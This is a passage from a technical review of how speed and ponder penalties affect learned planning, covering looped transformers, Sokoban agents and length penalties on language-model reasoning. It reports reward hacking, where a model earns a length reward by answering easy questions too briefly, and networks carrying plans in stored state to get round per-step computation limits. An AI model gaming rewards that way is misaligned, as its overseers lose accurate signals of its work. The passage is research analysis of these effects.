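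Generating one sequence at a time avoids this, because computation ends when the token stops. But attention at later tokens then requires keys and values that the model never computed. Leaving them out made the per-step models 0.03 to 0.04 bits per byte worse than the baseline. Reusing the keys and values from the stopping iteration restored almost all of their lead without measurably increasing the time taken, but the models still did not beat a looped model trained to run three iterations on every token.

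### Stopping well without a learned head

In modular-arithmetic experiments by Popescu and colleagues at Cambridge, models trained with fixed loss weights kept their advantage over models with learned halting heads even when the weights did not favour early steps. With equal weight on each of six loops, models using a simple confidence rule to halt reached 95% accuracy after an average of 2.19 loops and 98% after 2.66. Models with a linear halting head and a uniform prior needed 4.49 loops for both levels. Those with a larger head needed 4.30 for 95% and never reached 98%.

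Neither the equal-weight loss nor the confidence rule contains a speed penalty, but the models still learned to produce correct answers early, and their confidence indicated when they had one. Because a drop from six loops to about two can happen without a speed penalty, any account of what such a penalty achieves needs to be compared with this kind of training.

Popescu and colleagues then compared Ouro's halting head with simple exit rules on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using both model sizes. Some rules stopped when the model was confident enough, and others when its internal state had almost stopped changing. For each comparison, the researchers chose the best simple rule and its threshold on separate validation questions. These four results show how much the outcome varied:

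| Ouro version and benchmark | Halting head | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, HellaSwag | 72.8%, 3.94 iterations | 72.9%, 3.13 iterations |
| 1.4B, ARC-Challenge | 59.8%, 2.65 iterations | 59.5%, 3.12 iterations |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 74.4%, 3.33 iterations | 74.7%, 3.30 iterations |
| 2.6B, OpenBookQA | 43.4%, 3.78 iterations | 41.6%, 2.63 iterations |

In the twelve comparisons, the simple rule was more accurate in five, used fewer iterations in seven and did both in three. Many of the differences are small and come from single runs, so the result is closer to a tie than a win for the simple rules. A tie still counts against the learned head, because the simple rules need no training.

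The head did make good use of the model's iterations. At Ouro's most permissive threshold, Wu and colleagues found that its choices lowered the loss by 0.30 bits per byte compared with assigning the same average depth without regard to the token. Its weakness in the Cambridge comparison therefore means only that the model's confidence and internal state contain much of the same information, not that it fails to recognize hard tokens.

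### When extra iterations are worth their price

Wu and colleagues trained separate 140-million-parameter models, each with a fixed number of iterations, to measure how much depth could improve quality. The loss was 1.2236 with three iterations and 1.2047 with eight. This difference of about 0.02 is less than a tenth of the gap between their smallest and largest models. A ponder cost that removes those five iterations therefore reduces quality only slightly in this setting.

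However, when the researchers cut off the model trained at eight iterations after only three, its loss rose to 1.86. Training had spread the work over all eight iterations because they were available, although a model designed for three could do almost as well. The depth a model uses is therefore a poor guide to the depth its task requires.

This also complicates the evidence from Ouro, whose loss after one, two, three and four iterations was 2.49, 1.76, 1.33 and 1.25 bits per byte. Its loss changes much more steeply than that of the Apple models, but Ouro was cut short in the same way. A version trained under a limit of two iterations might come much closer to the four-iteration loss. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis that the smaller Ouro model kept its accuracy on grade-school maths problems down to about 2.5 iterations.

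Modular arithmetic gives clearer evidence that depth matters. When Popescu and colleagues ran every expression for the same number of loops, the equal-weight models needed an average of 4.5 loops to reach 95% accuracy and all six to reach 98%. Models trained with weights that favoured early loops needed 2.5 and 3.5. Training therefore shortened the calculation substantially but couldn't fit it all into one loop.

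On the same task, one model with a learned halting head, a geometric prior and β = 0.1 reached only 76.1% accuracy even when it ran all six loops, while a model with fixed weights from the same prior reached 100%. The prior gives the first model a penalty of about 0.036 nats for each additional loop up to the fifth, close to the penalty that barely affected the prediction of ordinary text in the Apple study. The learned weighting of the losses probably caused most of the shortfall in accuracy, since the fixed weights also favoured early loops but caused no such shortfall.

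A penalty that reduces the number of iterations could also make a looped model worse at handling harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's responses to HEx-PHI, a set of such requests, became less harmful as it ran more iterations, including more than it had used in training.

Neither the Apple nor the Cambridge study measured search. The Apple result averages over every token in a large body of text, most of which probably requires no planning. Suppose one token in a thousand benefits from a search that takes five more iterations and lowers that token's loss by 3 nats. Removing the search would raise the average loss by only 0.003 nats per token. Re-evaluating a model on different hardware could change the measured loss by more than that.

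At β = 0.1, the penalty for the five iterations would be about 0.14 nats on that token, far less than the 3 nats they take off the loss, so training would still favour the search. Reductions of this size are plausible. Among the Ouro tokens that ran more than one iteration at the most permissive threshold, the last iteration lowered the loss by an average of 1.1 to 1.7 nats, although cutting the model short exaggerates such gains. Even at β = 1.0, the penalty would be only about 1.4 nats, but in the Apple study that setting made the head stop nearly every token at the same shallow depth. A strong prior may therefore cut off a search that would lower the loss by more than the penalty, because the head no longer distinguishes between tokens.

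## Planning agents and priced thinking steps

Researchers have looked for learned search inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks have no built-in planner but still learn to form plans, which makes them useful for studying how a penalty on computation would affect planning.

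### Repeated steps within a move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used model-free reinforcement learning. The agent learns from rewards alone, without a separate model of the game's rules or a search procedure. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of recurrent layers that preserve the layout of the grid. On each move it runs the whole stack several times, and each run is called a tick. With three ticks, the network computes

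s_t = f(f(f(s_(t−1), i_t), i_t), i_t)

where i_t is the encoded picture of the board and s_(t−1) is the state left over from the previous move. The ticks share weights, like the steps in ACT, but their number is fixed and there is no halting unit. Because the state carries over, the network can continue on one move a calculation that it began on an earlier one.

The network with three layers and three ticks solved 99% of new levels at the standard difficulty after a billion steps of training. Three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%, and a large feed-forward network solved 96%.

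Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from extra thinking time. They forced trained agents to do nothing for up to ten moves at the start of a level, which gave the network more computation steps on an unchanged board. The agents then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

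A network can get serial computation from layers as well as ticks. After training on the medium levels, a network with nine different layers and one tick solved 94% of them, while one with three layers and three ticks solved 91.5%. Both run nine layers per move, but a penalty per tick would be three times as large for the second network.

### Reading the plan

A network might benefit from thinking time for reasons other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They required that a planner form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

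To find plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used only the activations at that square. The probes did far better than similar probes that used the picture of the board, so the network, rather than the probe, had probably computed the agent's future moves.

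Together, the predictions for all squares form a map of the agent's intended routes. The maps show the network extending several routes at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, it starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five moves, the maps became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

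The researchers then edited the agent's plans. They used two kinds of hand-made levels, 200 of each, in which the agent could take a short route or a long one and normally took the short one. They added the probe's directions to the network's activations to make it plan the long route, and counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by that route.

| Route edited | Layer | Edits that succeeded | With random directions |
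|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore affect behaviour, and they appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from thinking time. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps, networks with more readable plans gained more from five extra moves of thinking.

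In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their box probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead and had an F1 score of 86.4%, a measure that accounts for both missed and false predictions. Editing the plan changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate was 82.5%.

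### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) later traced part of the mechanism in the weights. It found that individual channels of the network's state store the plan. For example, a "right" channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Small sets of weights extend these routes one square at a time, so a long route takes many repetitions. At obstacles, the network writes negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few squares, so another route can take over. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

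This resembles search with backtracking, but it may not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an explicit objective. In their 2024 Sokoban paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They could not find a separate value for each plan, and the thinking time a level needed was only weakly related to the work a standard search algorithm did on it. However, the network does choose among alternatives through the competition between routes found a year later, and activation strength may serve as a rough score. The network is probably best described as a learned planner whose status as a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

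The network extends many routes in the same tick, so a penalty on serial steps would grow with the length of a route but not with the number of routes.

### Going in circles

The trained agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for each move. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and argue that the agent does it to gain time for planning. They recorded 13,702 loops on the medium levels, most of which began in the first five moves, when a mistake is most likely to ruin a level.

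The plans fit this explanation. On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at similar times without one. It then improved by 0.96 points per move during loops and 0.60 outside them. The two groups overlap considerably, so some loops may be accidental.

Interventions gave stronger evidence. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six moves before acting, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also made the agent stand still when it was about to start a loop, for as many moves as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 moves or more, which is the median length of a whole solution at the standard difficulty. So most of the loops seem to give the network time to compute, and the movement itself seems to have little effect.

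This only works if the network carries its unfinished plan from one move to the next. The 2025 study tested this by erasing what individual channels had carried over while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that store routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of erased channels doesn't explain the difference. This directly supports the concern in the 2019 paper that a model can use stored state to avoid a limit on the computation before each output.

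### A price per tick and a price per move

Whether a penalty discourages pacing depends on what it penalizes. Suppose a Sokoban agent with a halting head must run at least one tick per move and needs 17 ticks of planning before it can safely start a 30-move solution. It could run all 17 ticks on its first move and one on each of the others, or pace for 16 moves with one tick each and then start the solution.

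| | Think on the first move | Pace first |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 30 | 46 |
| Total ticks | 46 | 46 |
| Average ticks per move | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| Cost at 0.1 per move | 3.0 | 4.6 |

A penalty on total ticks is the same for both strategies. A penalty on the average number of ticks per move is lower for pacing, because the extra moves lower the average, and a cap of one tick per move would also allow pacing. Pacing incurs a larger penalty only when each move is penalized.

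Sokoban agents already lose reward for each move, so their planning developed under a speed penalty. Guez and colleagues list a penalty of 0.01 per move. Taufeeque and colleagues used 0.1 and also discounted future rewards by 3% per move, which further penalizes delay. Completing a level earns 10 points. At 0.1 per move, six moves of pacing lose 0.6 points, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of completing the level by at least six percentage points, and discounting raises that threshold considerably.

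Six forced thinking moves raised the average success rate by 4.7%, so pacing on every level wouldn't be worthwhile. The agent paces mainly where its plan is poor, as it should when thinking steps are penalized. The penalty therefore seems to make the agent selective about when to plan, but it does not stop the agent from planning. That is reasonable for efficiency, but it isn't what the proposal to discourage learned search needs.

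### The metacontroller

*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017) explicitly penalizes search. The agent fires a spaceship's thrusters once, and the ship then drifts for 11 time steps past up to five planets, with the goal of ending up at its mothership. Before acting, the agent can simulate possible thrusts.

The agent has four main parts. A controller proposes a thrust, an expert predicts where it would take the ship, and a memory stores the result so that the controller can make a better proposal. After each proposal, a manager decides whether to simulate it or use it in the real world. The manager minimizes

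L = L_P + Σ τ_k

where L_P measures how far the ship ends up from its target and τ_k is the price of one simulation with expert k. The sum covers all simulations in the episode. This is a ponder cost that counts imagined actions, and it has no remainder term because the manager learns by reinforcement learning, which can handle whole numbers of steps.

Hamrick and colleagues first trained agents with a fixed number of simulations. On the five-planet task, an agent that ran no simulations had an average error of 0.583. With a learned simulator that predicted the whole trajectory, the best agent's error was 0.117, and with a perfect simulator it was 0.068. Even a poor simulator that predicted only the final position reduced the error to 0.375.

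Training a quick response was therefore a bad substitute for search on this task. Some of the gap comes from the extra parameters in the expert and memory, but running two simulations instead of one, which adds no parameters, also tended to reduce the error. This is what the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues predicts for varied cases.

The researchers then trained metacontrollers, which choose how many simulations to run, up to ten, using seven penalties per simulation from 0 to 0.246. As the penalty rose, the agents ran fewer simulations, and at each penalty they ran more on difficult episodes than on easy ones. Their total loss, including the penalty for simulations, was typically 11% lower than that of the best agent with a fixed number of simulations when both used the learned trajectory simulator, and 15% lower when both used the perfect simulator.

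Fewer simulations generally mean a larger error, but the metacontroller's error was smaller than that of a fixed agent with the same average number of simulations. When the penalty per simulation was very low, its error was also smaller than the best fixed agent's, perhaps because it could stop once it had a good solution.

The highest penalty was 0.246 per simulation, so two simulations incurred 0.492, more than the learned simulator's entire benefit on an average episode (0.583 − 0.117 = 0.466). More than one simulation could therefore be worthwhile only on unusually difficult episodes.

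The manager could also choose between the two learned simulators, each with its own penalty for use. It normally used the more accurate one but sometimes switched to the poor one when that one's penalty was much lower. Penalizing one kind of search can therefore shift an agent to a less reliable kind with a lower penalty. Only 9% of these two-simulator agents did better than the best fixed agent. Hamrick and colleagues partly attribute this to a reward for randomness in the manager's choices, which made it simulate even when acting at once would have been best. PonderNet's reward for spread-out stopping times can have the same effect.

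However, engineers wrote the loop of proposing, simulating and revising, so the search was not learned. Only the manager was trained on the penalty for thinking steps. The controller and memory were trained on the task error alone, although the manager's choices affected how many attempts they got. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty reduces the use of an available search, but it can't show whether a penalty prevents training from creating one.

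### Agents that learn when to think

A fixed number of steps can also limit planning. *Thinker* (2023) gives a Sokoban agent a learned model of the game and a set number of steps in each planning stage. With a stage length of one, the agent doesn't use the model. At the end of training, agents that could plan still performed much better than those that couldn't, so training had not replaced planning with equally good immediate responses.

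*Learning When to Plan* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on their task reward minus a penalty for the tokens in their plans. On each turn, an agent can write a new plan before acting or act straight away. The penalty applies only to written plans, so a plan formed in the model's activations, as in the Sokoban networks, would not increase it.

In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) penalize an agent's internal computation steps. Their network encodes the agent's current observation, then refines the encoding by applying the same block up to eight times. After each step, a halting head determines whether the agent continues computing or acts. The agent's reward trains both the action and the decision to stop, and the loss includes a penalty proportional to the expected number of steps per decision.

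Across twelve tasks, the agents ran an average of 3.3 steps. The table compares their rewards on five of the tasks with those of the best policy that used a fixed number of steps. PickCube and RareEvent are robot manipulation tasks, and the others involve navigation. Each task has its own reward scale.

| Task | Adaptive agent | Best fixed policy | Step limit of the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
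| AntMaze | 0.521 | 0.510 | 4 |
| PickCube | 0.493 | 0.491 | 4 |
| AntMaze, with less variation in difficulty | 0.678 | 0.692 | 1 |
| RareEvent | 0.592 | 0.634 | 1 |
| FourRooms | 0.951 | 0.973 | 8 |

Across the twelve tasks, the adaptive agent earned a higher average reward than the best fixed policy on seven, tied on one and did worse on four. It did worse than always taking one step on two tasks and worse than always taking eight on FourRooms, so the halting head sometimes stopped too late and sometimes too early. A reference policy that chose the number of steps using difficulty estimates from the simulator did much better on most tasks. The adaptive agent usually closed less than a tenth of the gap between the best fixed policy and this reference.

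Salla and Stepputtis also prove that adapting to each state can be better than any fixed schedule with the same average. If one state in ten needs eight steps and the rest need one, an ideal agent averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7 steps with no loss in performance. Any schedule that ignores the state and averages 1.7 steps or fewer must do worse on the hard states. This helps designers who want efficiency, but an agent with a low average can still run full-length computation in the states where planning is most useful.

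Their penalty is averaged over decisions, so it has the weakness shown in the pacing example. An agent could lower its average penalty by spreading its planning over many extra moves, with one planning step per move. Their main network can't do this because it starts afresh from the current observation at every decision. An agent with memory could, unless the task also penalized moves or delay.

### The missing comparison

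No published experiment seems to have trained the same planning network with and without a ponder cost and then compared the networks' internal plans. Salla and Stepputtis penalize thinking steps, but their experiments measure reward and step counts. The Sokoban studies do measure internal plans, but only in networks that run for a fixed number of ticks.

In the closest experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the Sokoban agent the option to stand still and trained new networks with four different penalties for doing so, from 0.05 to 0.1 points. The penalty for an ordinary move stayed at 0.1. Agents with a smaller penalty for standing still did it more often and walked in fewer loops. The total number of steps spent standing still or looping stayed about the same or fell slightly, and the agents solved between 60% and 70% of levels.

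Halving the penalty for a thinking move therefore changed how the agents used their thinking time much more than how long they thought. This suggests the amount of planning is not very sensitive to the penalty in this range. But the researchers never made the penalty larger for a thinking move than for an ordinary move, and they measured loops and solved levels in the retrained networks, not the quality of their plans.

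A smaller DRC with one layer and one tick per move already uses the fewest ticks that a per-tick penalty could enforce. It still forms plans and improves them when it has time to think. It also paces, and forced thinking moves remove about 60% of its early loops. However, its plans are less accurate over long distances, and it solves fewer levels. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC without repeated ticks. This suggests that a per-tick penalty would probably make these agents plan less well within each move and rely more on planning across moves.

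A feed-forward network cannot pace because it carries no state. It still works out a plan within its layers on every move, and a probe could read its box moves with an F1 of 84.5%. After two billion training steps, it solved 59.4% of the medium levels despite having more than twice as many parameters as the three-layer, three-tick DRC, which solved 76.6%. Removing stored state may therefore substantially reduce capability without removing plans, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

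A direct test would add a halting head to the DRC and train it with penalties of several sizes, set separately for ticks and moves. If the penalty replaced planning with heuristics, the probes should predict distant moves less accurately, and editing the plan or adding thinking time should have less effect. If it only made planning more efficient, the plans should remain but form in fewer ticks. The test should include larger levels, because the existing network solved one only after 128 thinking moves, far more than it normally takes in training. Taufeeque and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so most of the computation would go to retraining, which took about two billion game steps for each of their original networks.

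## Length penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have used reinforcement learning to shorten this text. This amounts to a speed penalty measured in tokens. Readers can often see a model try one approach in the text, reject it and start on another, so the penalty's effect on search is easier to observe than that of a ponder cost.

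### Why a token counts as a step

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers. That token becomes part of the input to the next pass. In a model with 30 layers, a calculation within one pass can go through at most 30 layers in sequence. After writing 1,000 tokens, the model has run 1,000 passes in a row, and each could build on the text before it.

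Later tokens can also read the keys and values that the model stored for earlier ones. But each layer reads only what lower layers computed, so a chain of calculations through this route alone still ends after 30 layers. A longer chain has to go through the written text. Unlike the Sokoban agents, an ordinary transformer therefore can't continue a long search in its hidden state without a penalty, and a penalty per token is a reasonable way to penalize its serial computation.

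*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its reasoning model, describes written reasoning as an implicit search. The model writes out its attempts instead of building a search tree, and the number of tokens corresponds to the budget of a planning algorithm. It is unclear whether this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because a model that writes "alternatively" may not be scoring its options against any objective.

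To train such a model, researchers let it write several answers to the same question. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A length penalty lowers the reward for longer answers.

A length penalty counts the tokens the model actually wrote, so it avoids the gap between expected and realized steps that Graves found. It also changes the weights that do the reasoning, not just an exit policy.

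### Competing with shorter answers

The Kimi team compares each answer's length with the shortest and longest answers to the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

A right answer receives λ on top of its ordinary reward. A wrong answer receives λ only when λ is negative, so a short wrong answer earns nothing extra and a long one loses up to 0.5. Training starts without this length reward because the reward can slow learning early on.

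Suppose a model writes two right answers and one wrong one, and the length reward has full weight:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward for being right | Length reward | Total | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | +0.7 |
| Right | 6,000 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Training now favours the shorter right answer and makes the longer one slightly less likely, even though it is right. If the model had needed a long detour to get there, it would learn to avoid the detour. (With the length reward at less than about three quarters of full weight, the longer answer would stay above average.)

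If the 2,000-token answer were wrong instead, the long answer would still earn 0.5, but the average reward would fall to 0.17, so training would make the long answer more likely. The penalty therefore discourages long searches mainly on questions where the model can also succeed without one.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalize only right answers. Wrong answers earn zero, and a right answer earns

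1 − α · σ((length − mean)/standard deviation)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The mean and standard deviation come from the right answers to the same question, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.2, the two right answers in the example would earn about 0.95 and 0.85. Both are well above the group's average of 0.60, so training would encourage both.

Because the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, a right answer always gets a reward between 0.8 and 1 at this setting. Longer reasoning therefore always raises the expected reward if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.25. An improvement from 10% to just over 12.5% is enough on a hard question, but if a short answer to an easy question is already right 80% of the time, even perfect accuracy might only break even.

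Both formulas depend on relative length, so if every answer to a question became twice as long, no reward would change. Neither sets a fixed penalty per unit of computation. When a model already answers an easy question correctly every time, only length distinguishes its answers, and training keeps favouring the shortest, however short the answers have become.

A common variant of reinforcement learning makes this worse by dividing the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all the answers are right and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest answer gets a score of √3 however small α is. Arora and Zanette found that this normalization shortened the reasoning too quickly and sharply reduced accuracy, so they left it out.

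### Training to a requested length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question, with targets between 100 and 4,000 during training. The reward is

1 (if right) − α · |target − length|

with α at 0.0003. An answer that is 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3, so the extra reasoning pays only if it raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, however hard the question is. An answer that is 1,000 tokens too short also loses 0.3. This version, L1-Exact, is a way to control computation in either direction and works as a speed penalty only when the target is low.

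A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. Right answers earn

α · (target − length) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1

and wrong answers earn nothing. With the same α, a right answer that uses the whole budget earns 0.5, and one that finishes 1,667 tokens early earns the full 1. Saving more than that brings no further reward.

Other researchers cut off responses at a maximum length during training. A truncated response usually contains no final answer and counts as wrong. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes a method called ThinkPrune that lowers this maximum in stages so that the model can adjust.

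### Charging easy questions more

If a speed penalty is meant to remove waste, it should be heavier on easy questions. A method called ALP builds this into its formula. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give its reward as

1 (if right) − β · length · max(accuracy, 1/G)

where β is the strength of the penalty, accuracy is the share of the model's answers to that question that are right, and G is the number of answers it writes. With eight answers per question, each token costs β if all eight are right and an eighth as much if only one is. Unlike the relative formulas, this charge does grow when every answer gets longer.

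*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a bonus instead of a penalty. Its basic method, LASER, adds 0.5 to the reward for a correct answer that fits within a target length. Below the target, shorter answers earn no more than longer ones.

LASER-D sets separate length targets for easy, medium and hard questions and updates them during training. Each target is the shortest length expected to allow at least one complete correct answer. When the model writes eight answers to an easy question, at least six are correct, so the target only has to be long enough for about a sixth of the responses. For a hard question, only one of the eight may be correct, so the target has to be long enough for all of them, and the hardest questions carry almost no length penalty as a result.

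Newer methods vary the penalty in other ways. According to *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), a simple length penalty can suppress exploration. Its penalty applies only to right answers that are well above the shortest right length, and only once accuracy is improving steadily. *LEASH* (2026) raises the penalty while answers exceed a target length and lowers it when they are shorter. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the penalty among the steps of an answer according to how much progress each one makes, because important steps become rarer as the reasoning gets longer.

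### What happened to accuracy

Arora and Zanette trained two reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, the training of a small model on text from a larger one. They reported that the model with seven billion parameters used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, a penalty of α = 0.1 cut the average from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, α = 0.2 cut the average from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. They give this last reduction as 30%, but their token counts imply 36%.

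Some of the reduction came from the reinforcement learning itself. Without the penalty (α = 0), the same training also shortened answers on MATH and AIME, perhaps because these models had never been through reinforcement learning before. Compared with that run, the run with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME. This comparison is the fairest measure of the penalty's effect, and it shows that the penalty shortened answers to easier problems proportionally more.

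Arora and Zanette also prove that, in an idealized setting, the model with the highest penalized reward still gets every question right, because any right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one. But they assume that training can reach this model. In practice, their strongest penalty, α = 0.4, shortened the reasoning rapidly and lowered accuracy more than the weaker penalties did. They suggest that the model didn't have time to adapt, which would mean that training didn't reach the best model.

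Liu and colleagues retested several methods on the smaller DeepSeek model, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 5,042 | 28.9% | 15,956 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward, α = 0.2 | 78.1% | 1,135 | 28.1% | 5,628 |
| Cut-off at 8,192 tokens | 81.8% | 1,795 | 24.8% | 4,465 |
| Cut-off at 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 1,054 | 19.2% | 2,481 |
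| L1-Max, 4,096 tokens | 79.7% | 875 | 20.0% | 1,718 |
| LASER-D, base target of 4,096 tokens | 84.2% | 1,872 | 34.2% | 5,750 |

The model trained with Arora and Zanette's relative reward kept its accuracy on the hard problems but lost almost six points on the easier ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to reward hacking, in which the model earns the length reward by answering simple questions too briefly. Early in training, its accuracy fell while its total reward rose. However, Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that normally includes the normalization Arora and Zanette had rejected, which may explain part of the loss.

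The cut-offs hurt performance on hard problems most. More than 75% of the original model's responses to AIME problems were longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500. A cut-off treats these long responses as wrong even when they would have reached the right answer, so it trains the model to abandon the searches that take longest.

LASER-D reduced tokens by almost two thirds and improved accuracy on AIME by about five points. Some of the improvement may come from reinforcement learning itself, and five points is only about one and a half AIME problems, at 3.3 points each. The token savings were about the same on both sets, 63% and 64%, so setting separate targets by difficulty did not make the model save a larger share of its reasoning on the easier set.

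The results for larger models are similar. On a model with seven billion parameters, LASER-D raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 58.3% while cutting token use by 60%, whereas Arora and Zanette's reward lowered accuracy to 48.1%. On a model with 32 billion parameters, a variant of LASER-D cut token use by about a third on both MATH500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by about one point on each.

Kimi k1.5 shows a larger difference between easy and hard problems. The version with short reasoning scored 1.6 points lower than the version with long reasoning on MATH500 (94.6% vs. 96.2%) and 16.7 points lower on AIME, the harder set (60.8% vs. 77.5%). The length penalty isn't responsible for the whole difference, because its developers also shortened its reasoning in other ways, including merging the weights of two models.

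Length-controlled training can improve short answers. At about 750 tokens per answer, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 41.0% for the ordinary model it descends from. This is some evidence that training can transfer the benefit of long reasoning into shorter text, though L1-Max had also received much more training on maths. At this length, it scored only 11.9% on AIME 2025.

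### Longer reasoning and the most common answer

Several methods published in 2026 reportedly shorten reasoning with little or no loss in performance. *LEASH* shortened reasoning by 60% and kept performance competitive. *Shorten After You're Right* reduced length by 40% on logic problems while performance rose by 14 points, and by 33% on maths problems with no loss. To test how general this pattern is, Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several penalties at different strengths, keeping the rest of the training the same, and compared them on maths and programming problems.

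In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. Without a penalty, it wrote more than 12,000 tokens per answer and got 19.5% right. The best ALP penalty reduced this to about 6,600 tokens and raised accuracy to 24.7%. However, for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training without a penalty worked as well as the best penalty or slightly better. The researchers could not reproduce the reductions in length from another method, GFPO.

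A second measurement weakens the case for shorter reasoning. Nohara and colleagues asked each model the same question many times and checked whether its most common answer was right. The accuracy of the most common answer kept improving as the reasoning got longer, even where the average accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen.

For example, suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. With short reasoning, it gets the first right seven times and the second twice, and it gives the same wrong answer to the second five times. With long reasoning, it gets the first right five times and the second four times, and its wrong answers are all different. Average accuracy is 45% in both cases, but the most common answer is right for only the first question with short reasoning and for both with long reasoning.

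A length penalty can make single answers more reliable while reducing the number of problems the model can solve by a vote over many attempts. Tests of how a speed penalty affects capability should measure both, because a report of "no loss of accuracy" may refer only to single answers.

### Counting the visible search

Reinforcement learning can change how much a model searches in its written reasoning, or make that search more selective, without shortening the text. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection, correction and backtracking became more frequent during training. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning left the average length at about 7,140 tokens and hardly changed the total amount of backtracking. But the model backtracked more in the attempts that succeeded and less in those that failed, where the measured frequency fell from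 31.4 to 27.7.

Liu and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, their variant of LASER-D, and used another language model to label the behaviours in its answers to AIME problems as training progressed. Backtracking fell from over 30% of labelled behaviours to just above 10%. The shares of checking and of listing cases stayed about the same, and setting subgoals became slightly more common. They conclude that the model kept its core reasoning and dropped unnecessary backtracking.

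Those shares are of a smaller total, however, because the text became about a third as long. If the number of labelled behaviours fell in proportion, every 100 became about 33, and instances of backtracking fell from about 30 to 3 or 4. Instances of checking and of listing cases would also have fallen by two thirds, even though their shares did not change. The penalty probably reduced every visible kind of search, and backtracking the most.

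Aggarwal and Welleck compared the words one trained model used in answers of 512 and 4,096 tokens. Words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in the longer answers, after adjusting for length. Most words associated with exploration, though not "alternatively", were relatively more frequent in the shorter answers, so the smaller budget reduced checking more than exploration.

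Neither method shows how useful each instance was. A model may write "wait" out of habit and then repeat what it has just said. Liu and colleagues found that the original model did this repeatedly, even when asked for 1 + 1. Removing such phrases saves tokens without removing any search.

### Computation inside each token

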